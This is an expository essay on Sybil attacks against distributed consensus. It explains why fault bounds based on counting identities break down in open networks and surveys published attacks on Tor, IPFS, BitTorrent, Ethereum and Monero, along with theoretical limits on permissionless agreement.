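# Sybil Attacks and the Failure of Fixed-Membership Fault Bounds in Open Networks

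## What a fault bound promises and what it assumes

In distributed computing, a fault bound is the largest number or fraction of participants that can misbehave without breaking a protocol's guarantees. Distributed storage systems, certificate authorities and cryptocurrencies run the same service on many computers so that it survives when some of them fail or come under an attacker's control. The standard bounds, "fewer than a third" and "fewer than a half", are fractions of a list drawn up in advance, with one entry for each independent participant. An open network has no such list, because anyone may join under any number of names. In a Sybil attack, a single attacker creates enough names to exceed the bound.

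### Agreement and Byzantine participants

The computers usually have to agree on the order of incoming requests. If an account can cover only one of two payments, every copy of the ledger must put the same payment first. Protocols for this task are called state machine replication protocols, and researchers judge them by two properties. Consistency, also called safety, means that honest participants never settle on conflicting histories. Liveness means that every valid request eventually enters the history. The difficulty is achieving both, since a protocol can be consistent by never deciding anything.

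A Byzantine participant may behave in any way, including lying and coordinating with others, whereas a crashed computer only stops responding. The name comes from *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (1982), by Lamport, Shostak and Pease, in which generals camped around a city must agree on a plan by messenger although some of them are traitors. The smallest case has a commander and two lieutenants. Lieutenant 1 receives the order "attack" from the commander, but Lieutenant 2 reports having received "retreat", and Lieutenant 1 cannot tell which of them is lying. Because the commander may be loyal, Lieutenant 1 has to attack. But if the commander is the traitor and really did send "retreat" to a loyal Lieutenant 2, then Lieutenant 2 has to retreat for the same reason, and the two loyal lieutenants follow different plans. Engineers had generally assumed that three processors could tolerate one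 faulty one, until *Reaching Agreement in the Presence of Faults* (1980), by Pease, Shostak and Lamport, showed that no three-processor system can tolerate a Byzantine fault. At least four processors are needed to tolerate one such fault, and in general more than two-thirds of the generals must be loyal.

With digital signatures, Lieutenant 2 can no longer invent an order. Each signer generates a pair of keys, keeps the private key secret for signing messages, and shares the public key with everyone. Anyone with the public key can check that a signature came from the matching private key and that nobody has altered the message since. If the commander signs "attack" for one lieutenant and "retreat" for the other, the lieutenants exchange what they received, and each then holds two contradictory orders that only the commander could have signed.

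### Timing

The number of traitors a protocol can tolerate also depends on what it can assume about message delays. A network is synchronous when every message arrives within a time limit that the protocol's designers know in advance. If the limit is two seconds and an expected message has not arrived by then, the receiver can conclude that the sender is at fault.

Dwork, Lynch and Stockmeyer introduced two versions of a weaker assumption in *Consensus in the Presence of Partial Synchrony* (1988). In the first, a limit on message delay always holds, but nobody knows its value. In the second, the designers know the limit, but it begins to hold only at some unknown moment, called the global stabilization time. If the limit is two seconds, a message sent an hour before that moment may take an hour and two seconds to arrive. Some timing assumption is necessary because, with no limit at all, no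 deterministic protocol can guarantee agreement if even one participant may crash.

Designers cannot solve the problem by guessing a limit, because if they guess too low, honest machines soon count as faulty. *Practical Byzantine Fault Tolerance* (Castro and Liskov, 1999) points out that an attacker can cause this deliberately by slowing honest machines down until the others exclude them. This is generally easier than breaking into a machine.

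### The two standard bounds

Let *n* be the number of participants and *f* the number of Byzantine ones. Abraham, Devadas and colleagues (2017), in *Efficient Synchronous Byzantine Consensus*, give the two results side by side:

- Under partial synchrony, agreement requires *f* < *n*/3, with or without signatures.
- Under synchrony with signatures, agreement is possible for *f* < *n*/2.

Synchrony without signatures brings the limit back to a third, as the generals found.

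Some signed protocols tolerate any *f* < *n*, which exceeds the one-half bound. According to *Crash Omission Byzantine* (Decentralized Thoughts, 2021), the difference arises because the honest participants in those protocols agree among themselves but cannot necessarily prove the outcome to a client who was not watching. A ledger has to serve such clients, so the one-half bound is the relevant one here.

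The two bounds also use a single threshold for consistency and liveness, although each property can have its own. Lewis-Pye and Roughgarden (2025) separate them in *Beyond Optimal Fault-Tolerance*. If a protocol keeps consistency against any attacker controlling less than a fraction α of the participants, and liveness against any attacker controlling less than a fraction β, then α + 2β ≤ 1 under partial synchrony and α + β ≤ 1 under synchrony. Setting α equal to β gives the original bounds of one third and one half. Under partial synchrony, a designer who cares more about conflicting ledgers than about stalled ones can have consistency against any attacker with less than half of the participants, but can then guarantee liveness only against attackers with less than a quarter.

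### How a voting protocol uses the bound

With *n* = 100, the one-third bound allows *f* to be at most 33. In Castro and Liskov's protocol, usually called PBFT, a client sends a request to the current leader, who assigns it a position in the history and forwards it to all members. The members then exchange two rounds of votes on that assignment, and each acts once it holds 67 matching votes from different members. The client accepts a result when 34 different members report it, because at most 33 can be lying.

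The threshold cannot be higher than 67, since 33 members may never answer, and 67 is just high enough to prevent two conflicting decisions. Any two groups of 67 members out of 100 share at least 67 + 67 − 100 = 34 members. At most 33 of those are Byzantine, so at least one is honest, and an honest member does not vote for two different requests in the same position.

One more traitor breaks this guarantee. Suppose 34 members are Byzantine and 66 are honest. The traitors can send conflicting proposals to the two halves of the honest members and vote for both. Each proposal then gets 33 honest votes and 34 from the traitors, so both reach the required 67. The traitors can also stay silent, leaving the 66 honest members waiting forever for a sixty-seventh vote.

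In a synchronous network with 101 participants, 50 of them Byzantine, a decision can wait for no more than 51 votes, and two sets of 51 may share only one member, who may be Byzantine. Abraham and colleagues address this by relying on the time limit for message delivery. A member that reaches a decision notifies all the others, and the time limit guarantees that the notice reaches every honest member before the next round begins. Any 51 members the next leader consults therefore include at least one honest member that has received the notice. The higher bound thus depends on timely delivery for consistency, whereas in PBFT late messages can only delay decisions.

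The timing of the attacker's choices also matters. A static adversary chooses whom to corrupt before the protocol starts, while an adaptive adversary chooses as it runs, after seeing its messages. In the version that Abraham and colleagues use, an adaptive adversary can never release a participant it has corrupted, so its total stays limited to *f*. The overlap argument holds against both kinds of adversary because it works for any 33 members. Protocols that choose members at random are more sensitive to timing. For instance, the recovery procedure of Lewis-Pye and Roughgarden has a guaranteed expected running time only if the random order of participants is drawn after the attacker has committed to its choices.

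That procedure deals with attackers who exceed the bound. If two conflicting decisions in the same round of the 100-member example each carry 67 signed votes, then at least 34 members signed both, which proves that they broke the protocol. The procedure gets the honest participants to agree on whom to expel, undoes only recent transactions and starts again. An attacker that began with 55 members has 21 left among the remaining 66, which is less than a third. This arithmetic underlies one of the paper's results, that an attacker with less than five-ninths of the participants can cause one consistency violation but never a second. The result applies to protocols that guarantee liveness against any attacker below a third, and it assumes that messages around the time of the attack arrive within some known time limit, possibly a very long one. Expulsion accomplishes little if the attacker can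 rejoin under new names.

### What the arithmetic takes for granted

PBFT starts from a numbered set of replicas, each of which knows the public keys of all the others. Lewis-Pye and Roughgarden (2023), in *Permissionless Consensus*, call this the permissioned setting, in which the list of identifiers is fixed when the protocol starts running, each participant has exactly one identifier, and everyone on the list takes part at all times. The overlap calculation depends on all three conditions.

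Members must know the list to decide whose votes count. If two honest members work from different lists, each can collect 67 votes that are valid under its own list, and the two sets of voters need not overlap.

Members must also know how many members there are. If the network grew to 140 members but the threshold stayed at 67, two groups of 67 could form with no member in common. PBFT members also use the total, *n*, to identify their leader, the member whose number equals the remainder when the count of leadership terms so far is divided by *n*.

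The members must also be online. If 40 honest members switch off their machines, the remaining 60 cannot assemble 67 votes, even if all of them are honest. Counting only the members who seem to be online does not solve this. Two-thirds of 60 is 40, and if the network splits into two groups that each believe the other is offline, it can produce two separate sets of 40 votes.

Each entry must also be a separate entity. The calculation shows that two sets of votes share at least 34 *names*, and the conclusion that one of them is honest follows only if no attacker controls 34 names. Castro and Liskov explicitly assumed that machines fail independently, and advised that each should run a different implementation of the software and have its own administrator and root password. If 34 servers share one administrator, a single stolen password could give an attacker control of them all, even if whoever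 set them up was honest.

### Entities, identities, instances and principals

Counting the entries on a list might mean counting entities, identities, instances or principals. An entity is an independent actor. An identity is a persistent name under which an entity appears to others, usually a public key. An instance is one running copy of an AI agent. A principal is the person or organisation that an agent acts for and that is accountable for it.

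A company might run five servers under three keys. Two servers share the first key, two share the second, and one uses the third. Each server runs one copy of an agent that buys supplies for the company. This makes five instances and three identities but only one entity, the company, which is also the principal. A protocol that counts signed votes by key gives the company three votes. If a hospital hired the company to run the agents for the hospital's purchasing, the hospital would be the principal, but the company would still be the one entity controlling the keys.

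The first two terms come from Douceur's *The Sybil Attack* (2002), which named the problem. Douceur observed that a participant with no direct physical knowledge of the others perceives only their identities, and that most earlier research on electronic identity had focused on making identities persistent and unforgeable rather than ensuring they were distinct.

Signatures have this limitation. If two messages verify under the same public key, they came from the same sender, provided the owner has kept the private key secret. (Lamport and colleagues explicitly allowed for traitors sharing their keys.) Messages that verify under different public keys may also come from one sender, because anyone with a computer can quickly generate another key pair without permission. Verification uses only the key, the message and the signature, so it can't show whether two keys belong to the same party.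 A fixed-membership system relies on whoever compiled the list to know that they belong to different parties.

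## How one attacker becomes many participants

Because new key pairs are so easy to make, a Sybil attacker can present many identities and gain more influence than one participant should have. If 100 independent people each run one honest machine and one attacker joins with 50 key pairs, the attacker holds 50 of the network's 150 identities. That is exactly a third, which is one identity too many for a protocol with the one-third bound, so one participant out of 101 can break the protocol, just as 34 traitors could among 100 members. Changing the voting threshold does not help. A threshold of 100 votes or fewer allows two conflicting decisions, and a higher one lets the attacker block every decision by staying silent. Under a one-half bound, the same attacker would need 100 identities instead of 50.

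A Sybil attacker adds new identities to a network and leaves the honest machines alone. Impersonation, which signatures prevent, instead uses an identity that already belongs to someone else. A Sybil attack also differs from corrupting existing members, for example by stealing their passwords. To control at least a third of a fixed group of 100 machines, an attacker must break into 34 of them. An attacker can also combine corruption with a Sybil attack. After breaking into 10 of the 100 machines, the attacker needs only 35 new identities, since 45 out of 135 is a third.

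### A friendly network without an authority

To test whether participants could detect forged identities by themselves, Douceur set up a model that deliberately favors them. Every entity connects to a shared communication cloud, which delivers its messages to all the others within a bounded time. Attackers cannot block messages. Correct entities follow the rules and present one identity each. Faulty entities may do anything their limited resources allow, but they cannot break the cryptography. If participants cannot detect forged identities under these conditions, they will not be able to in a less reliable network either.

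The model has no central authority to certify identities. It also has no direct physical links between entities, because a cable to a particular machine would identify that machine.

A verifier, meaning a participant who wants to know whether two identities belong to different entities, can either test the identities directly or rely on participants it has already accepted to vouch for them. Douceur proved two lemmas about each method.

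### Testing identities directly

A verifier can directly confirm that two identities belong to different entities only by having them do something that one entity could not do alone. It therefore gives each identity a task that uses up a limited resource. The task must be easy enough for the weakest honest participant to complete.

Suppose an attacker has ρ times the resources of the weakest participant. If that participant's resources are enough to present one identity, the attacker can present one for each whole multiple of them it holds, or ⌊ρ⌋ identities in total (ρ rounded down). For example, an attacker with 50 times the computing power of the weakest participant can pass as 50 participants.

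This result gives the least damage an attacker can do. To stop the attacker doing more, the verifier needs a task that really does consume the resource, and Douceur described three:

- For communication, the verifier asks for replies and accepts only those that arrive within a short interval.
- For storage, the verifier sends each identity a large block of data that cannot be compressed, and later asks for small excerpts to check that the identity has kept it.
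- For computation, the verifier sends a random number and asks for a string containing it whose hash ends in a given number of zeros. A hash function turns any input into a short, unpredictable output, so the solver has to proceed by trial and error, while the verifier can check the answer in one step. Cryptocurrencies later built consensus protocols on puzzles of this kind.

The verifier also has to test all identities at the same time. Otherwise the attacker can complete the task for one identity and then reuse the same resources for the next, with no limit on the number of identities given enough time. If each puzzle takes an hour, one computer can get 24 identities accepted a day, and the 50 in the example in a little over two days.

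Storage tests offer a partial solution because the verifier can keep asking for new excerpts of the stored data for as long as an identity remains in the system. An attacker who reuses the same disk for several identities will eventually fail a request. But the test works only if the data fills most of an honest participant's disk, leaving little room for anything else. Douceur suggested making the data useful, for example by using files that the verifier wants to store anyway, encrypted differently for each recipient.

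### Relying on others to vouch

Testing everyone personally takes a lot of work in a large network, so a verifier might also accept any identity that *q* already accepted participants vouch for. With *q* = 10, ten attackers can each join honestly under one identity and then together vouch for as many forged identities as they like, none of which the verifier tests.

Fewer than ten attackers can do the same if they have enough resources. Let |*F*| be the number of faulty entities. Each can pass the direct test as many times as its resources allow, rounded down, so each loses less than one identity to rounding. If their combined resources equal those of *q* + |*F*| of the weakest participants, they can therefore present more than *q* identities in total. For example, three attackers with the combined resources of 13 of the weakest participants lose fewer than three identities to rounding, which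 leaves them with more than the ten they need.

Vouching also fails if the honest participants test identities at different times, even against an attacker with no more resources than the weakest honest member. Suppose there are 100 correct participants and *q* is still 10. The attacker divides them into ten groups of ten, presents one identity to the first group, passes its tests, and then reuses the same resources to pass the second group's tests under a different identity. After ten rounds, each of ten identities has ten honest participants vouching for it, and the verifier accepts them all. In general, the attacker gets ⌊|*C*|/*q*⌋ identities, where |*C*| is the number of correct participants. Raising *q* to 51 would reduce this to one, but every honest newcomer would then have to satisfy a majority of the network.

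The honest participants can avoid this by testing at the same time, but then an honest newcomer has to pass many tests at once. A newcomer can do this for communication, at least in the model, because one broadcast reply reaches everyone. It is probably impossible for storage, since space that holds one verifier's data cannot hold another's. For puzzles, Douceur found a shortcut. The newcomer strings together the random numbers from all the verifiers and searches for an ending that gives the whole string a suitable hash. Each verifier finds its own number in the string and accepts the string as a solution. An attacker could use the same shortcut to solve the puzzles for several forged identities, but a verifier that receives the same string from two identities will know that they are working together.

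### From a fraction of identities to a fraction of entities

If a system tolerates a fraction φ of faulty identities, and each faulty entity can present *g* identities, then by Douceur's formula the system tolerates only a fraction φ/*g* of faulty entities. With φ = 1/3 and *g* = 50, that fraction is 1/150.

The formula is an approximation, and it errs on the safe side. If a fraction *x* of the entities are faulty, they hold *gx* identities for every 1 − *x* that honest entities hold, so their share of all identities is *gx*/(*gx* + 1 − *x*). That share reaches φ when

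*x* = φ / (φ + *g*(1 − φ)).

With the same numbers, *x* is 1/101, which corresponds to the single attacker among 101 entities in the opening example. If creating identities requires no resources, *g* has no upper limit and the tolerable fraction of faulty entities falls to zero.

### Whether the attack is always possible

Douceur concluded that without a logically central authority, Sybil attacks are "always possible" except under "extreme and unrealistic assumptions". The assumptions, which follow from his lemmas, are that all participants have nearly identical resources, that they all test all identities at the same time, and that the number of participants needed to vouch for an identity exceeds the number of faulty entities in the whole system.

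The lemmas show what goes wrong when one of these assumptions fails. Calling the assumptions unrealistic for large networks is a judgement, but a reasonable one, because such networks mix old laptops with data centres and the number of faulty entities is likely to grow with the network. Still, Douceur acknowledged that some systems can tolerate attackers who can each forge only a few identities.

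The exception for a central authority also covers any body that hands out something scarce, whether or not it means to certify anyone. CFS, an early storage network, derived each machine's identity partly from its internet address, so it relied on the organisation that coordinates the allocation of those addresses. Hardware with a built-in key relies on the manufacturer. Douceur warned that designers may not notice this dependence until the other body changes its rules, citing a proposed privacy feature for internet addresses that would have removed much of the protection CFS assumed.

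In *On the Establishment of Distinct Identities in Overlay Networks*, Bazzi and Konjevod questioned a different premise of Douceur's model, that entities have no location. Real machines do have locations, and messages take time to travel between them. Suppose two honest machines, A and B, are a distance *d* apart, and the only attacker is less than *d*/2 from A. B can send a message to each identity and time the reply. The attacker can delay its replies to seem farther away, but it cannot make them arrive sooner, so none of its identities can appear to be within *d*/2 of B. A user who needs a file stored safely can choose ten identities that are provably close to A and ten that are provably close to B. The attacker can be behind identities in only one of the two groups, so at least ten different entities hold the file, although the user cannot tell which.

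That goal is more modest than telling any two identities apart, but it is enough for storing copies of a file. Bazzi and Konjevod extend the method to cases in which some of the measuring machines are corrupt. The method still depends on how many places the attacker can operate from, and anyone can now rent servers on several continents.

Many later defences let anyone create any number of identities without trying to detect forged ones, and tie influence to something else, such as computing power, locked-up money or connections to honest people. Dividing a fixed amount of computing power among 50 identities then gives an attacker no extra influence. Acquiring 50 times as much computing power still multiplies the attacker's influence by 50, so the fault bound becomes a limit on the attacker's share of the resource.

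### Attacks on running networks

The Tor network hides its users' internet addresses by passing their traffic through a series of volunteer-run relays. The first relay, called the entry guard, can see the user's address, and the last can see the traffic's destination. An attacker who runs both can link the address to the destination.

In July 2014 the network's developers found someone doing this. According to *Tor security advisory* (arma, 2014), the attacker signed up about 115 relays on 30 January, and they stayed in the network until 4 July. Some of them served as directories for hidden services, which are websites reachable only through Tor. When a user looked up a hidden service through one of these directories, the relay sent the service's name back along the route, encoded in a pattern of two message types. If the user's entry guard also belonged to the attacker, the guard could read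 the pattern and link the name to the user's address.

The 115 relays provided about 6.4% of the network's entry-guard capacity, far less than a third. But Tor relays don't vote, and each user depends on a few particular relays. At the time, each user had three entry guards. If each guard was chosen independently, weighted by capacity, the chance that at least one belonged to the attacker was 1 − 0.936³, or about 18%, and it rose as users switched to new guards over the months. Tor's monitoring software had reported the relays when they joined, but the developers decided that they were too small a part of the network to matter.

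An attacker needs a far smaller share of the network where the protocol gives a task to a small group. *Content Censorship in the InterPlanetary File System* (Sridhar, Ascigil and colleagues, 2024) describes an attack on the InterPlanetary File System (IPFS), which stores files on its users' computers and had about 25,000 nodes online at the time. The attack targeted only files the researchers had published themselves. Every node and every file on IPFS has a 256-bit identifier, and the 20 nodes with identifiers closest to a file's keep the record of where to find it. A node's identifier is a hash of its public key, so an attacker can generate many key pairs and keep only those whose identifiers are closer to the file's than any honest node's.

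Finding 45 such identities took less than 12 seconds, and running them all on one rented machine cost $0.16 an hour. The attacks succeeded 99% of the time. Twenty identities were not quite enough, because searches do not always reach the same 20 nodes. If the file was already available, the attack took up to 48 hours to have its full effect, because the honest nodes' existing records had to expire first. The attacker held less than 0.2% of the network's identities but almost all of those that mattered for the file.

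The same researchers proposed a defence that leaves the forged identities in place. When a publisher detects an unusual cluster of nodes around a file, it sends the record to every node in a wider region, large enough to contain about 20 honest nodes. The attacker can add identities to this region but cannot remove the honest ones. A downloader can check any file against its identifier, so one honest answer is enough. Voting lacks this protection because forged votes count against honest ones. The defence defeated every attack that the publisher detected.

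*Active Sybil Attack and Efficient Defense Strategy in IPFS DHT* (de Moura Netto, Cholez and Ignat, 2025) then showed a way around this defense. The researchers placed their identities to stay below the detection threshold and had them return false records instead of empty replies. IPFS stops searching once it has collected ten records, so many searches ended before they reached an honest node, and about 80% failed. The researchers propose using the wider region every time, without waiting to detect an attack, and searching along several separate paths. Together these measures stopped both kinds of attack.

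Forged identities can also cut off a single participant. In an eclipse attack, the attacker takes over all of a victim's connections, so everything the victim learns about the network, including any votes it counts, comes through the attacker, however many honest members there are elsewhere. In *Total Eclipse of the Heart*, Prünster, Marsalek and Zefferer ran such an attack 100 times against their own nodes on the live IPFS network. IPFS nodes regularly dropped the connections that seemed least useful, so the researchers made theirs look valuable by sending unrequested data and offering to relay traffic. They filled the victims' routing tables, the lists of known nodes, in under ten minutes and completely isolated about 75% of the victims within an hour. The IPFS developers have since closed the weaknesses that let this attack succeed with few resources.

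Cryptocurrency networks have similar weaknesses. Ethereum nodes limit how many of their listed peers can come from one block of internet addresses, and they also use an official list of nodes to find connections. In *Eclipse Attacks on Ethereum's Peer-to-Peer Network*, Shi, Liang and colleagues (2026) used 28 internet addresses over 100 days to get their own nodes onto that list. They also occupied the free connection slots of honest nodes, which raised their success rate in redirecting a victim's outgoing connections from 45% to 95%.

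A firewall that blocks incoming connections does not necessarily protect a node from being isolated. In *Are Unreachable Nodes Truly Safe?*, Shi, Zeng and colleagues (2026) tested this on the cryptocurrency Monero. They filled the address lists of reachable nodes with their own addresses, and those nodes passed them on to firewalled nodes. This isolated established nodes within 27 minutes in an emulated network of 1,200 nodes, and newly joined test nodes within 8 seconds on the real network.

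In *Real-World Sybil Attacks in BitTorrent Mainline DHT*, Wang and Kangasharju measured attacks that strangers were already running on the system BitTorrent users rely on to find each other's files. They searched for random identifiers that almost certainly did not exist and noted who claimed to own them. In 2011 there were around 300,000 forged identities, and 56% came from one operator who used only a few rented machines. This was possible because nodes did not check whether a peer gave the same identifier twice, so the operator could reply with a new random one each time and keep no records. Wang and Kangasharju saw no overt sabotage, and the operator seemed to be monitoring which files people published.

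A botnet is harder to detect because each identity has a real machine behind it. In February 2026, the operators of Kimwolf, a network of hijacked household devices such as TV boxes and routers, tried to connect 700,000 of them to the anonymity network I2P. Krebs on Security (2026) reported that I2P normally has 15,000 to 20,000 devices a day. The attempt overwhelmed the network, which was still running at about half its usual capacity more than a week later. The devices belonged to different households and had different internet connections, so a simultaneous test of their resources would have shown that they were separate machines but not that one group controlled them all.

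### When the attack pays

In *Quantifying Resistance to the Sybil Attack* (2008), Margolin and Levine replied to Douceur that even if an attack is always possible, it may not be worth carrying out. For a given system and goal, they argued, the attack pays only if the ratio of the prize to the cost of one identity exceeds a critical value. In the example of 100 honest members, the attacker needs 50 identities, so the critical value is 50. The prize must then exceed $50 if an identity costs $1, or $50,000 if it costs $1,000. If the attack works only half the time, the critical value doubles.

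Charging for identities also charges honest participants. Under a one-third bound, an attacker needs one forged identity for every two honest members, so if everyone pays the same fee, the honest members together pay twice what the attacker would. At $1,000 per identity, 100 honest members pay $100,000 to deter an attack that would cost $50,000.

The critical value rises with the size of the network in some systems and hardly at all in others. On Tor, an attacker who wants a given share of the traffic has to add relays as honest volunteers add theirs. A rough estimate in the comments under arma's advisory put the cost of the 2014 attack at $17,000, based on 115 servers at $30 a month for five months. The same attack on a network twice as large would have cost twice as much. On IPFS, the number of identities needed to hide a file depends on the 20 nodes responsible for it and hardly at all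 on the other 25,000. By Sridhar and colleagues' figures, hiding a file for a month after the initial 48 hours would cost about $123.

The calculation also requires the designer to know what the attacker wants and how much of the attacker's own resources each identity uses. Both were hard to foresee with Kimwolf. Its operators wanted a backup channel for controlling their botnet, and they told their followers that they had disrupted I2P by accident. Their identities ran on other people's devices and electricity, so requiring computation for each identity would have mainly burdened the owners of the TV boxes.

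## What agreement is possible when nobody knows who is present

Sybil attacks are only one of the difficulties of reaching agreement in an open network. In *Permissionless Consensus*, Lewis-Pye and Roughgarden separate three:

- **Unknown players.** Nobody knows in advance who might take part, or how many participants there will be.
- **Inactive players.** Participants can start or stop taking part at any time.
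- **Sybils.** Each participant can use any number of identities.

These difficulties are logically independent. A network with an unknown number of always-on sensors, each with its own factory-installed key, has only the first. A club with 100 named members who often switch off their computers has only the second. A fixed group of 100 always-on machines that can each create new keys at will has only the third. The difficulties also rule out different things, so a remedy for one may not help with the others.

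### When only the numbers are unknown

The mildest difficulty is not knowing *n*, the number of participants, or *f*, the number of Byzantine ones. *Byzantine Agreement with Unknown Participants and Failures* (Khanchandani and Wattenhofer, 2021) studies this problem in a synchronous network where everyone is always active and has exactly one identity. A participant learns that another exists only by receiving a message from it. Nobody can fake the sender of a direct message, but Byzantine participants can lie about what they heard from others, including others who do not exist. They can also announce themselves to some participants and hide from the rest, so the honest participants may never agree on how many participants there are.

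Agreement is still possible if fewer than a third of the participants are Byzantine, which is also the bound for a known group without signatures. Each participant replaces *n* in the usual voting thresholds with the number of participants it has heard from.

Suppose 67 participants are honest and 33 are Byzantine. Every honest participant sends a message in the first round, so each counts at least 67 participants, including itself. It acts once it has matching votes from two-thirds of the participants it counted. If all 33 Byzantine participants hide from one honest participant, it counts 67 and needs 45 votes, and all the votes it receives are honest. If all 33 announce themselves to another, it counts 100 and needs 67 votes, of which at least 34 are honest. Hiding lowers the threshold but also removes Byzantine votes, and in every case in between, at least 34 votes are still honest. Two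 conflicting decisions would therefore need at least 68 honest votes, but there are only 67 honest participants and each votes once.

Choosing leaders is harder, because protocols of this kind usually go through *f* + 1 leaders to be sure that at least one is honest, and here nobody knows *f*. In Khanchandani and Wattenhofer's protocol, participants instead put themselves forward as candidates. Each participant keeps a list of the candidates that enough others have confirmed, and works through it until a leader comes up a second time. By then, all the honest participants have followed the same honest leader in at least one round.

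### When identities are free

Unlimited identities are much more damaging. Lewis-Pye and Roughgarden prove that if nothing limits how many identities an attacker can run, no protocol can guarantee agreement against any fixed fraction of Byzantine participants, however small. This is true even if the network is synchronous, everyone is always active and the set of participants is known. Douceur's formula already put the tolerable fraction at zero for systems that count identities, and the new result extends this to protocols that use the identities' messages in any other way.

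The proof can be illustrated with 100 participants, each of whom starts with the value 0 or 1. The honest ones must all settle on the same value, and if everyone starts with the same value, they must settle on that one. Now suppose the network contains 99 identities that behave as if they started with 0 and 99 that behave as if they started with 1. This can come about in three ways:

1. Everyone starts with 0, and 99 participants are honest. The one attacker invents 99 identities that behave exactly like honest participants starting with 1. The honest participants must settle on 0.
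2. Everyone starts with 1, and 98 participants are honest. One attacker behaves like an honest participant that started with 0. The other invents 98 identities that started with 0 and one that started with 1. The honest participants must settle on 1.
3. Everything looks the same as in the second case, but the participant behaving as if it started with 0 is honest and really did. There is only one attacker.

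In the third case, the honest participant that started with 0 receives the same messages as in the first case, so it settles on 0. The other honest participants receive the same messages as in the second case, so they settle on 1. Two attackers make up 2% of 100 participants, but the same argument works for two among a million.

The remaining results of Lewis-Pye and Roughgarden therefore cover protocols that can tie influence to a scarce resource, such as computing power or stake (currency that a participant locks up to gain voting weight).

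### Four degrees of openness

Even with Sybils under control, what a protocol can achieve depends on how much its participants can know about who is active. Lewis-Pye and Roughgarden distinguish four settings, from the most open to the least:

| Setting | What participants can know about who is active | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Fully permissionless | Nothing | Bitcoin |
| Dynamically available | Everyone active is on a current list, but others on the list may be absent | Ouroboros |
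| Quasi-permissionless | Every honest participant on the current list is active | Algorand |
| Permissioned | The list never changes, and every honest participant on it is active | Tendermint |

In the two middle settings, the list usually consists of the public keys that hold stake. It changes as stake changes hands, and participants who have received different messages may temporarily have different versions of it. Ouroboros is the protocol behind the cryptocurrency Cardano. Algorand is a cryptocurrency that uses rounds of voting similar to PBFT's. Tendermint is a voting protocol that leaves the choice of members to an outside process, which open networks based on it, such as Cosmos, must supply.

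The examples show the most open setting in which each protocol works as intended. Some protocols, including Ethereum, give different guarantees in different settings.

### Endless newcomers

In the fully permissionless setting, no deterministic protocol (one that makes no random choices) can guarantee that the participants ever reach a decision. This holds even in a synchronous network with signatures, and even if attackers have a tiny share of the resources and only crash or send messages late.

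In a fixed group with *f* faulty members, a deterministic protocol may need *f* + 1 rounds, because a different faulty member can disrupt each round until none are left. An open network never runs out of faulty participants, because new ones can keep arriving. Suppose 1,000 new participants with equal resources arrive in every round, contribute once and leave. If one in each thousand is faulty, attackers have only 0.1% of the resources, but every round has a new faulty participant.

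The proof shows that these attackers can keep the outcome open forever, with either value still possible. First, the outcome can be open at the start. The proof divides the participants into 1,000 groups, so that each round brings in one member of every group. If all the groups start with 0, the outcome must be 0, and if they all start with 1, it must be 1. If the outcome were settled in advance for every combination of starting values, then switching the groups from 0 to 1 one at a time would reach a group whose switch changed the outcome. But the faulty participants may all belong to that group and crash before sending anything. Nobody else could then tell which value the group had, so the outcome could not depend on it. At least one combination must therefore leave the outcome open.

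A similar argument shows that the outcome can remain undecided from each round to the next. If the outcome depended on whether one late message reached a particular recipient in time, that recipient might also be faulty and crash before passing on that information.

This proof holds even without Sybils. It shows only that an endless run is possible, and such a run may be extremely unlikely. Garay, Kiayias and Leonardos proved that a randomized protocol based on Bitcoin can make the probability of failure as small as its designers like, provided that the network is synchronous and attackers have less than half of the computing power. Losa and Gafni found a deterministic protocol for the dynamically available setting that tolerates crashes and late messages from participants with less than half of the active stake. It works because participants can ignore any identity that is not on the initial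 list of stakeholders, which limits the number of faulty identities.

### Delay or absence

A list is not enough if the network is only partially synchronous, meaning that messages can take arbitrarily long to arrive until some unknown moment. In such a network, no protocol can guarantee agreement in the dynamically available setting, even if it makes random choices and every participant is honest.

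The reason is that a participant who hears nothing from another cannot tell whether the other is absent or its messages are late. Suppose 100 honest participants are on the list, and divide them into two groups of 50, A and B. Consider three situations:

1. Only group A is active. Its members all start with 0, and their messages arrive promptly. They must settle on 0 without waiting for group B, which may never come back.
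2. Only group B is active. Its members all start with 1, their messages arrive promptly, and they must settle on 1.
3. Both groups are active. Group A starts with 0 and group B with 1. Messages within each group arrive promptly, but messages between the groups are delayed until after both groups would have decided in the first two situations. Partial synchrony allows this because the delays can last for any finite time.

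In the third situation, group A receives the same messages at the same times as in the first, so its members settle on 0. Group B receives the same messages as in the second, so its members settle on 1. On a ledger, the two groups could confirm different payments that spend the same money.

Letting the protocol make random choices does not help. Suppose it fails with probability at most ε. In the third situation, each group settles on its own value with probability at least 1 − ε, so the two groups disagree with probability at least 1 − 2ε. If ε is 1%, they disagree at least 98% of the time. Disagreement is a failure, so this contradicts the assumed bound whenever ε is below a third.

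PBFT avoids the disagreement by stopping, since neither group of 50 can supply 67 votes. But it would also stop in the first situation and wait forever for group B. A protocol for the dynamically available setting has to continue with whoever is active. Counting computing power or stake instead of names makes no difference, because the argument still holds if everyone has equal amounts of both. It also holds if everyone knows all 100 participants and each has only one identity, so absence alone can cause the problem.

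Khanchandani and Wattenhofer found the same ambiguity in their model, where everyone is always active but nobody knows how many participants exist. Group A cannot tell whether group B's messages are late or group B does not exist. They extended the argument to the other version of partial synchrony, in which a limit on message delay always holds but nobody knows its value. If the limit is longer than either group needs to decide, both can decide before any message between them arrives.

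### Confirmation at network speed

Absence also makes protocols slower, even in a synchronous network. Designers have to choose a cautious limit on message delays, so the real delays are usually much shorter. If the limit is 10 seconds and messages take a tenth of a second, a member running a protocol like PBFT can proceed as soon as it has 67 matching votes, without waiting for the limit to pass. Lewis-Pye and Roughgarden call a protocol optimistically responsive if, whenever everyone is honest, the time it takes to confirm a transaction depends only on the real delays. They prove that no protocol can be optimistically responsive in the dynamically available setting.

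Suppose a protocol guaranteed confirmation within 20 times the real delay, or two seconds in this example. Group A must then confirm a payment within two seconds if group B is absent, and group B must do the same for a conflicting payment if group A is absent. If both groups are active but messages between them take the full 10 seconds, each group confirms its own payment about eight seconds before it receives any message from the other. To avoid this, a protocol must base its waiting time on the assumed limit, so a longer, more cautious limit slows down every confirmation.

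In a fixed group, conflicting signed votes expose the members who broke the protocol. Neu, Tas and Tse found that in the dynamically available setting, where participants may be absent, no protocol can reliably produce such evidence after a conflict if attackers can have half or more of the resources.

### What full attendance makes possible

These limits disappear in the quasi-permissionless setting, where every honest participant on the current list is active. Lewis-Pye and Roughgarden prove that a deterministic protocol can guarantee consistency and liveness under partial synchrony in this setting, as long as attackers always hold less than a third of the stake. This is the same bound as for a fixed group, even though the list changes. Such a protocol can also confirm transactions at network speed.

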